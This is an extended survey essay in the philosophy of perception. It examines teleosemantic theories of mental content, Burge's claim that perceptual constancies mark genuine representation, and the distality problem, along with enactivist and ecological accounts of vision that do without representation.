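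In 1992 Paul Pietroski invented a story about which the two theories give different answers. The kimu are color-blind until a mutation gives some of them an internal state that is caused by red things and that they enjoy having. Every morning these kimu climb a hill to see something red, and so happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan accepts that the state represents something like "fewer snorf this way", because that is what made climbing useful. On Neander's theory it represents red. Most people would probably side with Neander, since a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk up to a red flag even if it were surrounded by snorf.

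### Bacteria, plants and water pumps

Coliva reports that Burge thinks representation cannot be reduced to states without accuracy conditions, or replaced by reliable causation, information processing or functional covariation. He argues, among other things, that theories like Dretske's and Millikan's imply that representation occurs in far too many places.

The bacteria followed the magnetic field, as their ancestors had usefully done, but this time a bar magnet made the field point up. This seems to explain their behavior fully, and saying that they misrepresented the sediment adds nothing. Burge thinks the same is true of plants, paramecia and water pumps. We could assign accuracy conditions to all of them, but he writes that invoking such conditions "gains no empirical traction" (quoted in de Sá Pereira 2023, *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness*).

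Burge is right about how widely these theories apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan's theory arguably implies that all living things represent. Nicholas Shea's more recent theory requires a system to produce its result in response to a range of inputs. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't qualify, but it would barely qualify if it also closed them when the light changed.

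Some defenders accept this result. Marc Artiga, for example, argues that Burge begs the question by assuming that talk of representation explains nothing about simple organisms. Vicente points out that someone can accept an intuitive difference between sensing and perceiving but treat it as one of degree or complexity. Bacteria might then have a very thin kind of representation and people a much richer one. This position is consistent, but it answers Burge only if the thin kind explains something that causes, correlations and functions do not.

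Burge has a similar problem with vision, though. Frances Egan would explain why faint stripes look slow in the same way that Burge explains the dying bacteria: an unusual cause produced a state that normally has a different cause. If misrepresentation adds nothing to the explanation of the bacteria, Burge has to say what it adds in the case of the stripes. Morgan argues in *Mindless accuracy* that even plants have states with accuracy conditions, so having such states can't be what makes something psychological. Burge would deny that plants have them, but his denial depends on his claims about explanation.

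Other defenders of teleosemantics raise the threshold for representation. Schulte (2015), in *Perceptual representations*, combines teleosemantics with Burge's insights by requiring that the system producing a sensory representation have constancy mechanisms. Butlin (2020) instead requires that the consumer use separate processes to generate behavior and to coordinate it with conditions in the environment. Either proposal would exclude many simple organisms. So the charge that teleosemantics attributes representation too widely counts against particular theories, but not against the whole approach.

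Burge holds that psychology doesn't need a reduction of representation to biology. Vicente replies that whether psychological properties are nothing over and above biological ones is an open question, to be answered by trying out reductions. Many teleosemantic theories are meant as discoveries about what representation is, much as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. People could explain a lot about water before they had heard of hydrogen, and vision scientists can likewise discuss accuracy without mentioning natural selection, even if accuracy turns out to depend on it. But the reduction works only if accuracy and biological success are related in the right way, and Burge argues that they are not.

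### A detector that is nearly always wrong

Burge thinks there is a "root mismatch" between biological function and accuracy. Biological functions concern fitness, the practical matter of surviving and reproducing. Accuracy is a relation between a state and the world, and does not in itself benefit an animal. Graham, in *The Function of Perception*, quotes him as saying that predator detectors have the function of initiating avoidance behavior, and that this initiation, not the detection, contributes to survival.

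For example, an animal might hear 1,000 rustles in the grass, 20 of them from a predator. Running away lowers its fitness by 1 unit, and staying when there is a predator lowers it by 1,000. A sensitive detector that fires at every rustle is right only 20 times out of 1,000, and the animal loses 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 units by running each time. A selective detector that fires for 15 of the 20 predators and 5 of the 980 harmless rustles is right 990 times out of 1,000. But the animal then runs 20 times and fails to run from 5 predators, so it loses 20 + 5 × 1,000 = 5,020 units. Natural selection would therefore favor the sensitive detector, even though it is much less accurate.

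Accuracy still matters here, because both detectors lose fitness through their errors. A perfect detector would lose only 20 units. But some errors reduce fitness much more than others, so selection doesn't simply favor the detector that is right most often.

Whether the jumpy detector is ever wrong also depends on what it represents. The example assumes that it represents a predator, but if it represents a rustle, it is right every time. This is the natural interpretation on Dretske's theory. The chance of a predator is 2 percent for any rustle, and the detector's firing does not raise it, so the firing carries no information about which rustles are dangerous. Millikan would say that the detector represents a predator, since running away has helped only when there was one. On her theory it makes 980 errors, and each is also a biological failure because there was no predator to escape, even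 though the animal benefits overall from running at every rustle.

Vicente doesn't think Burge's example can be dismissed by disputing what the animal's state represents. Such an animal will flee from sudden shadows and changes of color as well as from sounds, and false alarms could still be useful whatever the state represents. He therefore accepts that accuracy and useful behavior don't always go together, but he denies that this shows accuracy isn't a biological matter. On Dretske's account, selection gives the state two functions, indicating something and causing a movement. A state can fail at one and succeed at the other, just as a hand can be good for eating and bad for climbing.

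Graham criticizes the general principle behind Burge's argument, which seems to be that a trait can have the function of doing something only if doing it furthers fitness in itself. This is too strict, because hardly anything does. Pumping blood, for example, helps an animal indirectly, by carrying oxygen to the muscles and the brain, but biologists still call it the heart's function because it helps explain how the animal stays alive. Accurate vision helps explain this too. In De Sá Pereira's example, a tiger creeping up on a deer has to keep track of the deer's size and position. He argues that hardly any hunt would succeed if the tiger's perception were inaccurate.

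These replies show that representing accurately can be a biological function. Graham concludes only this much, and allows that Burge may have shown that the content of a representation doesn't reduce to function. The heart has the function of pumping blood, but this doesn't explain what blood is. In the same way, perception could have the function of representing the world accurately even if function didn't explain what representing is.

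### The toad and the distant worm

A theory that appeals to biological function to explain content must also explain why perception is about things in the environment. When a toad sees a worm, the worm reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, signals travel up the optic nerve, and T5(2) cells fire. The *distality problem* is to explain why the firing represents the worm and not the light or the image, which are closer to the firing in the causal chain. A separate question is whether the toad represents the worm as food or as something long and moving. Philosophers often call this the *vertical* problem and the distality problem the *horizontal* one.

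Millikan can answer fairly directly that retinal images don't feed toads. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, makes the same point about dragonflies, which have neurons that respond to small moving targets and help them catch their prey in about 95 percent of attempts. We explain a successful flight by the presence of a mosquito, not by a pattern of light on the dragonfly's eye. Artiga thinks this solves the horizontal problem, but not the vertical one.

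The difficulty is greater for a theory like Neander's, which explains what a state represents by what it responds to. Toads respond to worms *by* responding to images of worms, and Neander agrees that selection favored both responses. She replies that the toad's visual system responds to the image in order to respond to the worm, and not the other way around, so the cells represent the worm.

Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, argues that Neander's rule doesn't solve the problem, because it can move content too far from the retina. He imagines insects that turn red whenever they eat potassium, and toads that need potassium and so snap at these insects only when they are red. The toads respond to the redness as a means of responding to the potassium. Neander's rule then implies that their visual state represents a potassium-rich snack, but she thinks sensory states like this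 represent only visible surface features.

Schulte's own solution relies on constancy. According to a passage that Balthazar quotes, the toad's cells normally fire for an elongated object 1 centimeter high whether its image on the retina is 2 degrees or 32 degrees high. By the formula for visual angle, the object is about 29 centimeters away in the first case and less than 2 centimeters away in the second. An object at 29 centimeters with an image 32 degrees high would be more than 16 centimeters high, much too large for a toad to eat. The normal cases have in common a small, elongated, moving object rather than one size of image, so Schulte concludes that the cells have the function of responding to such objects.

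Schulte adds a *naturalness* condition. Where a state has several normal causes, it represents the most natural one, meaning the one we can specify with the fewest "ors". This answers the possible objection that the normal cases also share an image that is either 2 degrees high with signs of a large distance, or 32 degrees high with signs of a small one, and so on. For the potassium case, he adds an *immediacy* condition. Redness and potassium are equally natural, so the toad's state represents the redness, which is closer to it in the causal chain.

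Balthazar notices that constancy helps only if the toad's ancestors used it. Suppose they caught every worm at the same distance. They might have been able to recognize worms at other distances, but the image would have been the same size every time the cells did their job. Selection could then have favored responding to that image just as much as responding to the worm.

### Garson's three objections

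Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* (2019) compares this solution with the one Dretske offered in 1986. Dretske imagined an animal that can detect the same thing in different ways. If either the sight or the sound of a snake puts the animal into the same state, it would be arbitrary to say that the state represents the sight or the sound, so it represents the snake.

Garson objects that constancy is just one way of getting from many stimuli to one state. In all the standard examples, it also works within a single sense. Schulte's argument for constancy is Dretske's argument for the more general idea, and Schulte gives no reason for restricting it to constancy. Garson considers the reply that Schulte only wanted to explain sensory perception, but answers that a more general theory is better, other things being equal.

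He also thinks the naturalness condition is ad hoc. Dretske avoided the condition by pointing out that some animals can learn new signs of the same thing. A kangaroo rat that knows rattlesnakes by sight and sound may learn to recognize their smell. Because the list of stimuli can always grow, there is no fixed list for the rat's state to represent, but all of the stimuli come from snakes.

Garson's remaining objection is that the potassium case has nothing to do with the distality problem, because everyone agrees that the toad's state is about the insect. The case only raises the question of which property the state attributes to the insect. This is the vertical problem, which a solution to the distality problem doesn't have to solve. Garson recommends keeping Neander's general theory and adding Dretske's solution to the distality problem.

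Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replies that these criticisms fail and also argues against the Dretskean alternative. There is good reason to doubt that alternative, because if distal content requires learning, an animal with an entirely innate visual system can't see anything in its environment. Dretske himself later seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement, keeping it only for content that explains behavior.

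Learning may not get rid of the list of stimuli, either. Garson says that the rat has a mechanism with the function of responding to whatever stimuli it comes to associate with the state. But that phrase is itself a description of stimuli, and it covers every case, including those the rat hasn't learned yet. To prefer the snake, Garson may need something like Schulte's naturalness condition after all. Artiga notes, following Kim Sterelny, that distinguishing natural properties from artificial combinations is a problem for philosophy in general, so Schulte's condition may be less ad hoc than Garson thinks.

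Garson's point about generality is stronger if only the distality problem is at issue. But Schulte also wants to answer Burge's charge of overextension, and the restriction to constancy helps with that. If a bacterium had a light sensor as well as a magnet, and either could steer it downward, two different stimuli would produce the same state in it, but it would not have constancy.

### The brightest patch in the scene

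Balthazar's more fundamental objection is that constancy doesn't remove the proximal candidates, because a visual system can achieve constancy only by responding to something in the stimulation that stays the same.

His example is the rule, familiar from anchoring theory, that the highest luminance counts as white. A visual system that follows this rule has some constancy. When the light dims evenly, a white surface's luminance falls but is still the highest in the scene, so the surface keeps looking white. Being the highest luminance is a property of the stimulation. It is present whenever the system correctly sees white, and also when uneven lighting causes the illusion that a gray surface is white. So the system seems to have at least as much of a function to respond to the highest luminance as to whiteness.

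Schulte's other conditions don't obviously help. Immediacy favors the light over the surface, because the light is closer to the perceiver. Having the highest luminance doesn't obviously fail the naturalness condition either, since it isn't a disjunctive property. It is a relation between one patch of light and others, but some relations, such as distance, are as natural as any property.

Balthazar adds that the causes of color in a surface are relational too. An electron absorbs light only if the light has exactly the energy the electron needs to reach a vacant higher level. In his simplified example, a material with vacant levels 2.2 and 3.0 electron volts above its electrons' current level absorbs light of those two energies and lets the rest through. We could instead describe the surface by its reflectance, but very different physical structures can produce the same reflectance. Some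 philosophers think this makes reflectance a long disjunction and therefore not very natural.

Balthazar admits that the rule about the highest luminance is a simplified example, and human vision doesn't follow it consistently. He thinks a realistic mechanism would raise the same problem, because it too has to work from features of the stimulation. This seems correct, but those features might be much less natural. A visual system that judges size from texture, converging lines and differences between the two eyes' images responds to many different patterns, and it is hard to say what they have in common except that objects of a certain size usually cause them.

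The argument from chemistry also doesn't apply to size. A worm's height isn't a list of different physical structures, and Balthazar himself mentions spatial distance as a standard example of a perfectly natural relation. So Schulte's theory may work for his own example, the toad, even if it leaves the content of color perception indeterminate. That would still be awkward for Schulte, since color and lightness are among the best-studied constancies.

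### Whether constancy completes the reduction

Schulte and Burge both think that sensory representation requires constancy and that bacteria don't have it. They disagree about whether we can explain what constancy is without using the idea of representation.

Schulte thinks we can. On his account, a state tracks a property such as size if it stays the same when the property does, even as the stimulation varies. He describes tracking only in terms of states, properties and how they vary together. If natural selection favored a mechanism for producing such states, and the naturalness and immediacy conditions pick out one of their causes, we have an account of what the states represent. On his view, earlier teleosemantic theories left out constancy, and adding it completes the reduction.

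On Burge's definition, though, a constancy is already a capacity to *represent*. Explaining representation by constancy would then be circular, and Schulte's account would describe only a kind of tracking. Burge takes the constancies to show where explanations in terms of correlation and function are no longer enough and psychological explanation has to begin. Schulte doubts that this position is coherent, and Vicente finds it poorly supported. Burge accepts that sensory registrations have biological functions, and Vicente asks why the states that formation laws produce from them could not have the biological function of representing.

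To answer Schulte, Burge has to show that representing a property takes more than tracking it with a mechanism that natural selection favored for tracking it. The best evidence would be an evolved mechanism that met all of Schulte's conditions but that scientists could explain completely without mentioning accuracy. This would be a counterexample to Schulte's reduction, but Burge could use it only if he could also show that human vision can't be explained in the same way.

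## Whether constancy is necessary or sufficient for representation

A critic of Burge's criterion can look for counterexamples of two kinds: perception without constancy, and constancy without representation. Burge defines a constancy as a capacity to represent, which rules out the second kind, so critics use the word more broadly. According to Jonathan Cohen's survey *Perceptual Constancy*, the textbook meaning is just stability in perceptual response.

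### Seeing distance by turning the eyes

When you look at something nearby, your eyes turn inward until their lines of sight meet at it. This is *convergence*. If the eyes are a distance *a* apart, the angle between the lines of sight is γ and the object is straight ahead, its distance is

D = (a/2) / tan(γ/2)

With eyes 6.3 centimeters apart and an angle of 3.6 degrees, D = 3.15 / tan 1.8°, or about 100 centimeters. The visual system needs some signal of how the eyes are turned and a calculation that suits the distance between the eyes. But it doesn't need to assume anything about the world, such as that the texture of the ground is even.

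Judging distance from the convergence of the eyes works only at short range. Misjudging the angle by 0.1 degrees shifts the estimated distance by about 3 centimeters at 1 meter but by more than a meter at 6 meters. Ganson and colleagues accept that convergence doesn't help beyond about 6 meters, and they mention that a few psychologists doubt people use it at all. Burge, however, treats judging distance this way as a clear case of perception, so on his view it should involve a constancy.

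Burge counts seeing distance by convergence as a perceptual constancy, which he calls "distance constancy". A red circle, a blue square and a rough black moving body send very different light to the eye, yet the visual system can use convergence to place all three at the same distance. Ganson and colleagues reply that psychologists posit no such constancy. A gray card looks equally gray whether it is square or round, but nobody calls this lightness constancy. Lightness constancy requires the visual system to separate reflectance from illumination, and Ganson and colleagues see nothing similar for distance. If any stability counted as constancy, taste would have it too, since people can still detect the juniper in slightly diluted gin.

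They are right about Burge's example, because an object's color and shape don't affect the convergence angle. But the angle does vary with the direction of gaze. For an object 1 meter away, it is about 3.6 degrees straight ahead and 3.1 degrees when the object is 30 degrees to the side. A visual system that ignored direction would place the object at the side about 15 centimeters too far away. To get the distance right, the visual system has to separate the effects of distance and direction on the angle. Burge could have used this as his example of distance constancy.

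Burge would still face another problem, because constancies are supposed to overcome underdetermination. He argues that convergence leaves something undetermined, since there may be no object where the lines of sight meet. Ganson and colleagues reply that convergence still determines the distance to that point.

Burge could instead say that distance counts as perceived because of other constancies. Gross explains in *Perception and the Origins of Temporal Representation* that Burge doesn't require a separate constancy for everything an animal perceives. For example, Burge thinks perceivers can represent time because their sensitivity to time is tied to the perception of other things. Human vision has many constancies, so convergence doesn't refute the claim that every perceptual system has some.

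Gross also shows that this indirect route has limits. Burge argues that all perceivers must represent time, because acting on a perception takes time and the animal has to retain the perception until it acts. Gross accepts Burge's framework and imagines a simple animal that perceives red and opens an orifice 100 milliseconds later to absorb a nutrient. The nutrient normally stays for at least 5 seconds after the color appears, and the animal is full after 2 seconds. The timing of these events is enough to explain how the animal feeds, and adding "now" to what it represents adds nothing to the explanation. By Burge's standard, then, we shouldn't add it.

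A tie to constancy is therefore not enough to give a state a particular content. Gross's test is whether the content explains something, not whether there is a constancy. Distance passes easily, because the distance at which people see a cup helps explain how far they reach.

Schwarz, in *Review of Tyler Burge*, complains more broadly that Burge merely stipulates that perception requires constancy. Schwarz asks how sensations of smell or heat could affect our beliefs if they had no content, and whether our sense of temperature doesn't sometimes misrepresent. For example, lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has just been in ice water. Burge can reply that the feeling correctly registers heat flowing into the skin, and that only the belief about the water is wrong. This is plausible for warmth, since the feeling tracks heat flow better than the water's temperature. Schwarz's charge of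 stipulation also goes too far. He quotes Burge as saying that a system achieves objectification by exercising constancies, "and I am inclined to believe only by" exercising them, which sounds more like a conjecture.

### A fly that allows for its own turning

Fruit flies turn in the direction their surroundings move. If the scene drifts left, the fly turns left, which makes its image of the scene drift right. A fly that couldn't tell its own movement from the world's would then turn right, and could get trapped turning back and forth.

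Suppose a fly is turning right at 100 degrees per second while the image drifts left at 120. If its nervous system can predict from its motor commands that the turn will cause drift of 100 degrees per second, it can subtract that amount. The remaining 20 are due to movement in the surroundings. The fly can thus respond in the same way to the same movement in the world, even when the image moves very differently. Like convergence, this requires no guess about the environment.

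Ganson and colleagues expect Burge to call this "computation without representation", as he does in similar cases. They object that human vision has to solve much the same problem whenever the eyes move, and that psychologists treat seeing direction as ordinary perception. They say Burge seems to deny that some cases of direction constancy are genuine, but doesn't justify the denial.

Burge's definition lets him reply that the fly's constancy isn't perceptual, as he says of the homing salmon's. He claims only that *perceptual* constancies are sufficient for representation.

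But the comparison with convergence is awkward for Burge. The fly subtracts one signal from another, and the human visual system calculates distance from the positions of the two eyes. Both have all the data they need, yet Burge calls convergence perception and would presumably call the fly's subtraction mere computation. He could reply that people attribute the distance to a cup whose shape and color they also see, while the fly's subtraction may only affect its steering. This distinction is sensible, but it concerns how the system uses the result, whereas Burge's test for perception was supposed to be how the system forms its states.

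### Reactions that never change

Suppose an opera singer in a café belts out "coffee please". The sound may shatter a glass, and the waiter may bring a coffee. We have to mention what the words mean to explain why the waiter brings the coffee, but not to explain why the glass shatters.

Ganson and colleagues use this example to introduce Dretske's contrast between bacteria and rats. The bacterium *E. coli* moves toward suitable temperatures because heat changes the shape of its receptors, which sets off chemical reactions that affect how it swims. If the receptor states came to indicate something else, the bacterium would still respond to them in the same way. A rat that has found treats near the white walls of a maze will follow white walls, but it will stop when the treats are gone. What the white walls indicate therefore affects the rat's behavior.

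A reaction can be as rigid as the bacterium's even if a constancy triggers it. Suppose a toad that can't learn snaps at anything of a certain real size, whatever its distance. If things of that size stopped being food, the toad would keep snapping. Ganson and colleagues allow that its visual state may have a meaning, but they don't think this meaning explains the snapping. They conclude that constancies are not sufficient for content that explains behavior.

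Gross suggests that Burge can reply that the content explains how the visual system maintains the constancy, whether or not the behavior is flexible. Burge also argues against Dretske that learning presupposes representation. This seems right in the example, since the rat has to see which walls are white before it can learn that white walls go with treats. Dretske's contrast shows when an animal can learn what a color or size is a sign of, but the animal may already represent it before learning this.

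Whether constancy is sufficient for representation therefore depends on whether we need accuracy conditions to explain it. If we do, the content of the toad's state helps explain its constancy, however rigid the toad's behavior is. If Egan is right that we don't, Burge's argument fails for animals that behave flexibly as well as for the toad.

### Why it should matter that the cause is distant

Adams and Maher argue that Burge has not found a relevant difference between constancies and simpler responses. Shivering in mammals has the function of indicating a drop in core temperature, and it can go wrong by occurring without one, yet Burge would not call it a representation. The main difference they see is that a constancy mechanism has the function of indicating something outside the body, and they ask why that should create a standard of accuracy.

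Burge says that constancies in a sense separate appearance from reality. Adams and Maher answer that constancies only separate two real things, since the image on the retina is just as real as the table that causes it. They also don't think it matters that the image varies. A sphere has the same outline from every side, but it would be odd if we could perceptually represent cubes but not spheres.

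The sphere is a weak example because its image still grows as you approach and its shading changes with the light. Besides, a constancy is a capacity to cope with variation, and someone can use it even when little varies.

The point about distance is better, but Burge doesn't disagree with it. He denies that an ant's running total represents the way to its nest, so he can't think that a useful correlation with something distant is enough for representation. Adams and Maher's argument is a bigger problem for Schulte, who tries to explain representation in terms of tracking and biological function.

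### Mechanisms that cannot correct themselves

Adams and Maher's other main objection uses Haugeland's distinction between *derivative* and *original intentionality*, where "intentionality" means being about something. If two people agree on a secret signal, its intentionality is derivative because its meaning comes from their agreement. Not all meaning can be derived in this way, so something must have original intentionality, and Burge needs perception to have it.

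Adams and Maher think that original intentionality requires being originally "beholden" to a norm. If Nat says that the window should be shut, someone else has to shut it, but if he tells himself to shut his mouth, he can comply. So the window is only derivatively beholden to a norm, while Nat is originally beholden to one. They say that a system is originally beholden to a norm of accuracy only if it can change its own behavior when it is inaccurate, and that constancy mechanisms can't do this.

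They require only that a perceiver be able to respond to mistakes, not that it always be right, correct every mistake, or have concepts. They cite some evidence, which they admit is uncertain, that adult vervet monkeys punish infants for false alarm calls and reward correct ones. If so, this social training might make the monkeys' visual experiences originally beholden to accuracy.

Burge would reject the requirement. As Gross notes, Burge believes that some norms apply to an animal even if it is not aware of them, and that these norms do not reduce to biological ones. Appealing to correction is also a problem, because a change corrects an inaccuracy only if it responds to a state that was already inaccurate. An autofocus camera adjusts its lens until the image is sharp, but this doesn't make the blurry image false. Adams and Maher might say that accuracy and the ability to correct mistakes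 arise together, but they don't show that one is impossible without the other.

The disagreement matters less for people than for simple animals. Adams and Maher accept that constancy mechanisms can contribute to genuine representation as parts of larger systems, and people can discover that they have misperceived something. Burge thinks an animal can perceive inaccurately even if it cannot discover its mistakes.

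### Incomplete constancy

Adams and Maher also use under-constancy, in which responses fall short of the distal value, to challenge Schulte's claim that frogs respond to the real size of objects, not the size of the retinal image. They say that size constancy mechanisms respond to real size only sometimes, so what they track is less definite than Schulte and Burge suggest.

Springle takes under-constancy as evidence that the constancies probably don't have the function of representing things as they are. She cites a 1902 experiment in which Franz Hillebrand asked people to arrange cords on a table so that the cords looked parallel. People set them farther apart at the far end. With perfect constancy, parallel cords would have looked parallel, and a long hallway would not seem to narrow. Gary Hatfield, whose work Springle draws on, argues in *On Perceptual Constancy* that perception aims at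 representations stable enough to guide action and help us recognize things, rather than at full constancy.

Suppose a 10-centimeter ball at 1 meter puts someone into a certain visual state, but at 5 meters it takes a 12-centimeter ball to produce the same state. The state might represent 10 centimeters, which is slightly wrong for the distant ball, or 12 centimeters, which is wrong for the near one. Or it might represent something vaguer, such as roughly 10 to 12 centimeters, which is right for both. We can't tell from the responses alone which of these the state represents.

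They do rule out the size of the image. The distant ball would have to be 50 centimeters wide to produce the same image as the near one. Burge requires a capacity to represent an attribute as the same despite *significant* variation, so he can accept errors of this kind or less precise content. Hatfield's view still involves representation. Under-constancy counts against the idea that perception recovers exact physical values, but Burge's criterion doesn't depend on that idea.

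### Whether sensing and perceiving come apart

Olin largely accepts Burge's criticism of philosophers who tie perception to concepts, but not his boundary between perception and sensation. She thinks some of the strongest evidence for constancy suggests that constancies match something unchanging in the stimulation itself. She cites a 1994 finding by Foster and Nascimento that ratios of cone responses could in principle support color constancy. Like the luminance ratios in lightness perception, these ratios stay about the same when the light changes. A visual system that responds to them responds consistently to the surfaces, but also to a pattern at the receptors. In that case, perception might just be sensitivity to more complicated patterns.

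Ratios alone can't explain constancy in ordinary scenes, because the visual system needs the rest of the scene to tell a shadow from dark paper. This doesn't fully answer Olin, because the rest of the scene also reaches the eye as patterns of light. Burge has to show that we explain more by relating these patterns to surfaces than by describing the patterns alone.

Burge can answer several of the other objections by stating the criterion more carefully. A perceptual system needs some constancies, but not a separate one for each attribute, and they can be imperfect. They also have to be perceptual, which excludes the salmon's steady heading. With these changes, the claim that perception requires constancy survives as a conjecture about actual animals, and the claim that constancy is sufficient remains trivially true. The comparison between convergence and the fly is harder to answer, because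 no rewording of the criterion explains why one calculation yields a representation and the other does not. Burge has to settle that with his argument about explanation rather than by appeal to constancy.

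## Accounts of vision without representation

Burge thinks explaining the constancies requires states with accuracy conditions. James Gibson and several later psychologists and philosophers accept that people see stable sizes, shapes and shades, but explain this largely or wholly without such states. They still have to explain illusions, since on most of these views visual perception itself is never inaccurate.

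### Gibson and the horizon

Gibson thought psychologists made perception look harder than it is by starting from a single still image. He started from the *ambient optic array*, the pattern of light that reaches a point of observation from all directions and changes as the observer moves. In *On the Concept of the “Visual Angle” in an Optic Array*, he says that people treat the law relating an object's visual angle to its distance as self-evident. He thought the laws relating parts of the array to parts of the environment were less obvious and needed more study. He looked for invariants, which are relations in the array that specify the layout of the surroundings, so that the visual system only has to detect them.

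One example is the *horizon ratio*, which Sedgwick described in 1973. Rogers (1996), in *The horizon-ratio relation as information for relative size in pictures*, defines it as S/H, where S is the distance in the image from an object's base to its top and H is the distance from its base to the horizon. Suppose an object of height *T* stands on flat ground at a distance *Z* from an eye at height *E*. The horizon is always at eye level, so the pinhole equations give

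S = fT/Z and H = fE/Z, and therefore S/H = T/E

The distance cancels out, so if your eyes are 1.6 meters above the ground, a 4.8-meter tree has a horizon ratio of 3 however far away it is. With *f* at 20 millimeters, S is 9.6 millimeters and H is 3.2 when the tree is 10 meters away. At 20 meters they shrink to 4.8 and 1.6, but the horizon still crosses the tree a third of the way up. You could therefore get the tree's height from the ratio and your eye height without estimating its distance. To compare two trees you don't need your eye height, because a tree with a ratio of 3 is one and a half times as tall as a tree with a ratio of 2.

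Rogers tested whether people use the horizon ratio in pictures. Nine graduate students of design and illustration and five from other fields saw a horizon and a vertical line on a screen, and drew a second line that looked the same real height at a different distance. When the first line was entirely below the horizon, the lengths they drew followed the ratio closely, with average slopes of 1.07 and 1.13, where 1 is a perfect match. When the first line crossed the horizon, the slopes fell to 0.78 and 0.40, mostly because people avoided drawing very long lines. In another experiment, people gave systematic answers even without a horizon, and Rogers suggests that they imposed one of their own.

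*Relative size perception at a distance is best at eye level* found a similar pattern in real scenes. People in a hallway and outdoors compared sizes more accurately when the objects were near eye level, which suggests they used information that doesn't depend on perceived distance.

These results support Gibson against the idea that people always work out size from distance. But S/H equals T/E only if the ground is flat and the object stands on it. The ratio gives the wrong height for a lamp hanging from a ceiling. A visual system that relied on it would do well in the usual cases and produce illusions in the others. Burge describes formation laws as working this way, so he could count the horizon ratio as one.

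Gibson attributed illusions to poor information or to a failure to pick up available information. The screen in Gilchrist's shadow experiment, for example, hid most of the alcove. The lost information explains why people did worse with the screen, but not why they saw a particular dark gray instead of nothing definite.

### Knowing what will happen when you move

In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, O'Regan and Noë (2001) describe seeing as a way of exploring the world. A perceiver has practical mastery of *sensorimotor contingencies*, the rules by which stimulation changes with movement. Some rules come from the eye, as when the image expands as you walk forward or goes blank when you blink. Others come from the object, as when a coin's outline narrows as the coin turns. O'Regan and Noë suggest that the visual quality of shape is the set of distortions a shape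 would undergo as it or the viewer moved. On this view, a slanted plate looks round because the perceiver's brain is attuned to how the outline would change.

O'Regan and Noë's best example is a straight line. If you look at the middle of a long horizontal line and then look above it, its image on the flattened-out retina becomes curved. A conventional theory would add a mechanism that corrects the curve. O'Regan and Noë point out that if the eye moves *along* the line instead, the same receptors stay on the line's image and the stimulation doesn't change. It wouldn't change even if the optic nerve scrambled the signals, because it would scramble them in the same way before and after the movement. The brain could therefore detect straightness without building a corrected picture.

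They also mention people born blind with cataracts who later gained their sight. One was surprised by how much a round coin seemed to change shape when it turned. A boy of 13 or 14 could not understand how his father's large face fit into a locket. These reports fit the theory, since neither person had learned how visual stimulation varies with angle and distance, but they also fit any other theory on which constancy depends on experience.

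With new glasses, head movements shift the image by unusual amounts, so things seem to distort until the brain adjusts. A sensorimotor theorist can say that in this and other illusions, the perceiver is ready for changes that would not occur. But this readiness sounds like something that can be right or wrong. O'Regan and Noë stress that the knowledge is practical, so the perceiver need not predict anything or be able to state the rules, though practical readiness can also fail to fit a situation.

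O'Regan and Noë compare the perceiver to a missile whose guidance system has mastered how the image of an airplane shifts when the missile turns. Burge would presumably explain the missile's behavior without mentioning representational accuracy. If human mastery is of the same kind, the theory needs something else to explain why people see and missiles don't. O'Regan and Noë add that a creature is visually aware of something only if it uses its mastery in thought and planning. This condition concerns what happens after constancy is achieved, so it leaves open whether constancy itself involves representation.

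### Wiring instead of assumptions

Nico Orlandi argues in *The Innocent Eye* (2014) that vision produces representations but doesn't use any to produce them. Rescorla, in a review of the book, explains the idea with an optical smoke detector. The detector works because smoke deflects light, and saying that it represents this fact explains nothing more. Similarly, on this view, our visual system works in a way that suits a world where light usually comes from above, without containing the assumption that it does.

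Orlandi, in *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception*, applies this to shaded discs that people normally see as bumps lit from above, although they could be hollows lit from below. On a Bayesian model, the visual system has a prior in favor of light from above. But the image also fits infinitely many other scenes, and Orlandi asks why the system considers only bumps and hollows. The best answer seems to be that in our world this pattern of light usually comes from one or the other. If the pattern can narrow the options from infinitely many to two, Orlandi sees no reason why it can't narrow them to one. Orlandi (2011) similarly argues that a theory without inference can explain ambiguous figures just as well.

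Researchers can learn what usually causes a pattern by searching large collections of photographs of natural scenes. This approach, *natural scene statistics*, offers an explanation of why a gray dot looks darker on a light background than on a dark one. In natural scenes, bright surroundings tend to go with bright targets. If a dot in bright surroundings sends only 50 units of light to the eye, it is probably a dark surface in strong light, such as a reflectance of 0.25 under 200 units. If an equally luminous dot has dark surroundings, it is more likely a lighter surface in weaker light, such as a reflectance of 0.5 under 100 units. People see the two dots as different because such patterns usually come from different surfaces, although in the illusion the surfaces are the same.

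Rescorla objects that explaining where priors come from doesn't make them redundant. The net force on a planet still explains its acceleration after we have explained that force by the masses of other bodies. He also cites experiments in which people's priors changed. In one, Ernst exposed people to objects whose stiffness was correlated with their luminance, although the two are normally unrelated, and stiffer objects began to look brighter. Orlandi says that experience rewires the visual system in such cases. Rescorla replies that this doesn't explain why a particular experience leads to a particular wiring.

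Rescorla has a point, but Burge need not take a side in this dispute because he too denies that the visual system represents its formation laws. Orlandi agrees with Burge on the main issue. *Vision and abstraction* (Mole and Zhao 2015) quotes a passage from Orlandi's book saying that taking something to be constant despite changing proximal conditions "constitutes an early representational capacity." The illusions Orlandi discusses are therefore ordinary misrepresentations that arise without any false assumption.

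### Responding to the world without saying anything about it

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013). They argue that no amount of covariation is enough for content, even with a biological function added. The number of rings in a tree trunk covaries with the tree's age, but the rings don't represent the tree as old, accurately or inaccurately. Natural selection can make an animal respond to a certain kind of thing, so that its perception targets that thing, without giving the animal any state that is accurate or inaccurate. Hutto and Myin think content requires shared practices, above all those of language. They also criticize O'Regan and Noë for describing perception as resting on knowledge, which seems to bring content back in.

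Hutto and Myin can treat an illusion as a response to the wrong thing. A frog that snaps at a pellet fails to get food, but it has not represented anything falsely. When people say that the gray square behind Gilchrist's screen is dark, only their judgment is false, because judgments have content.

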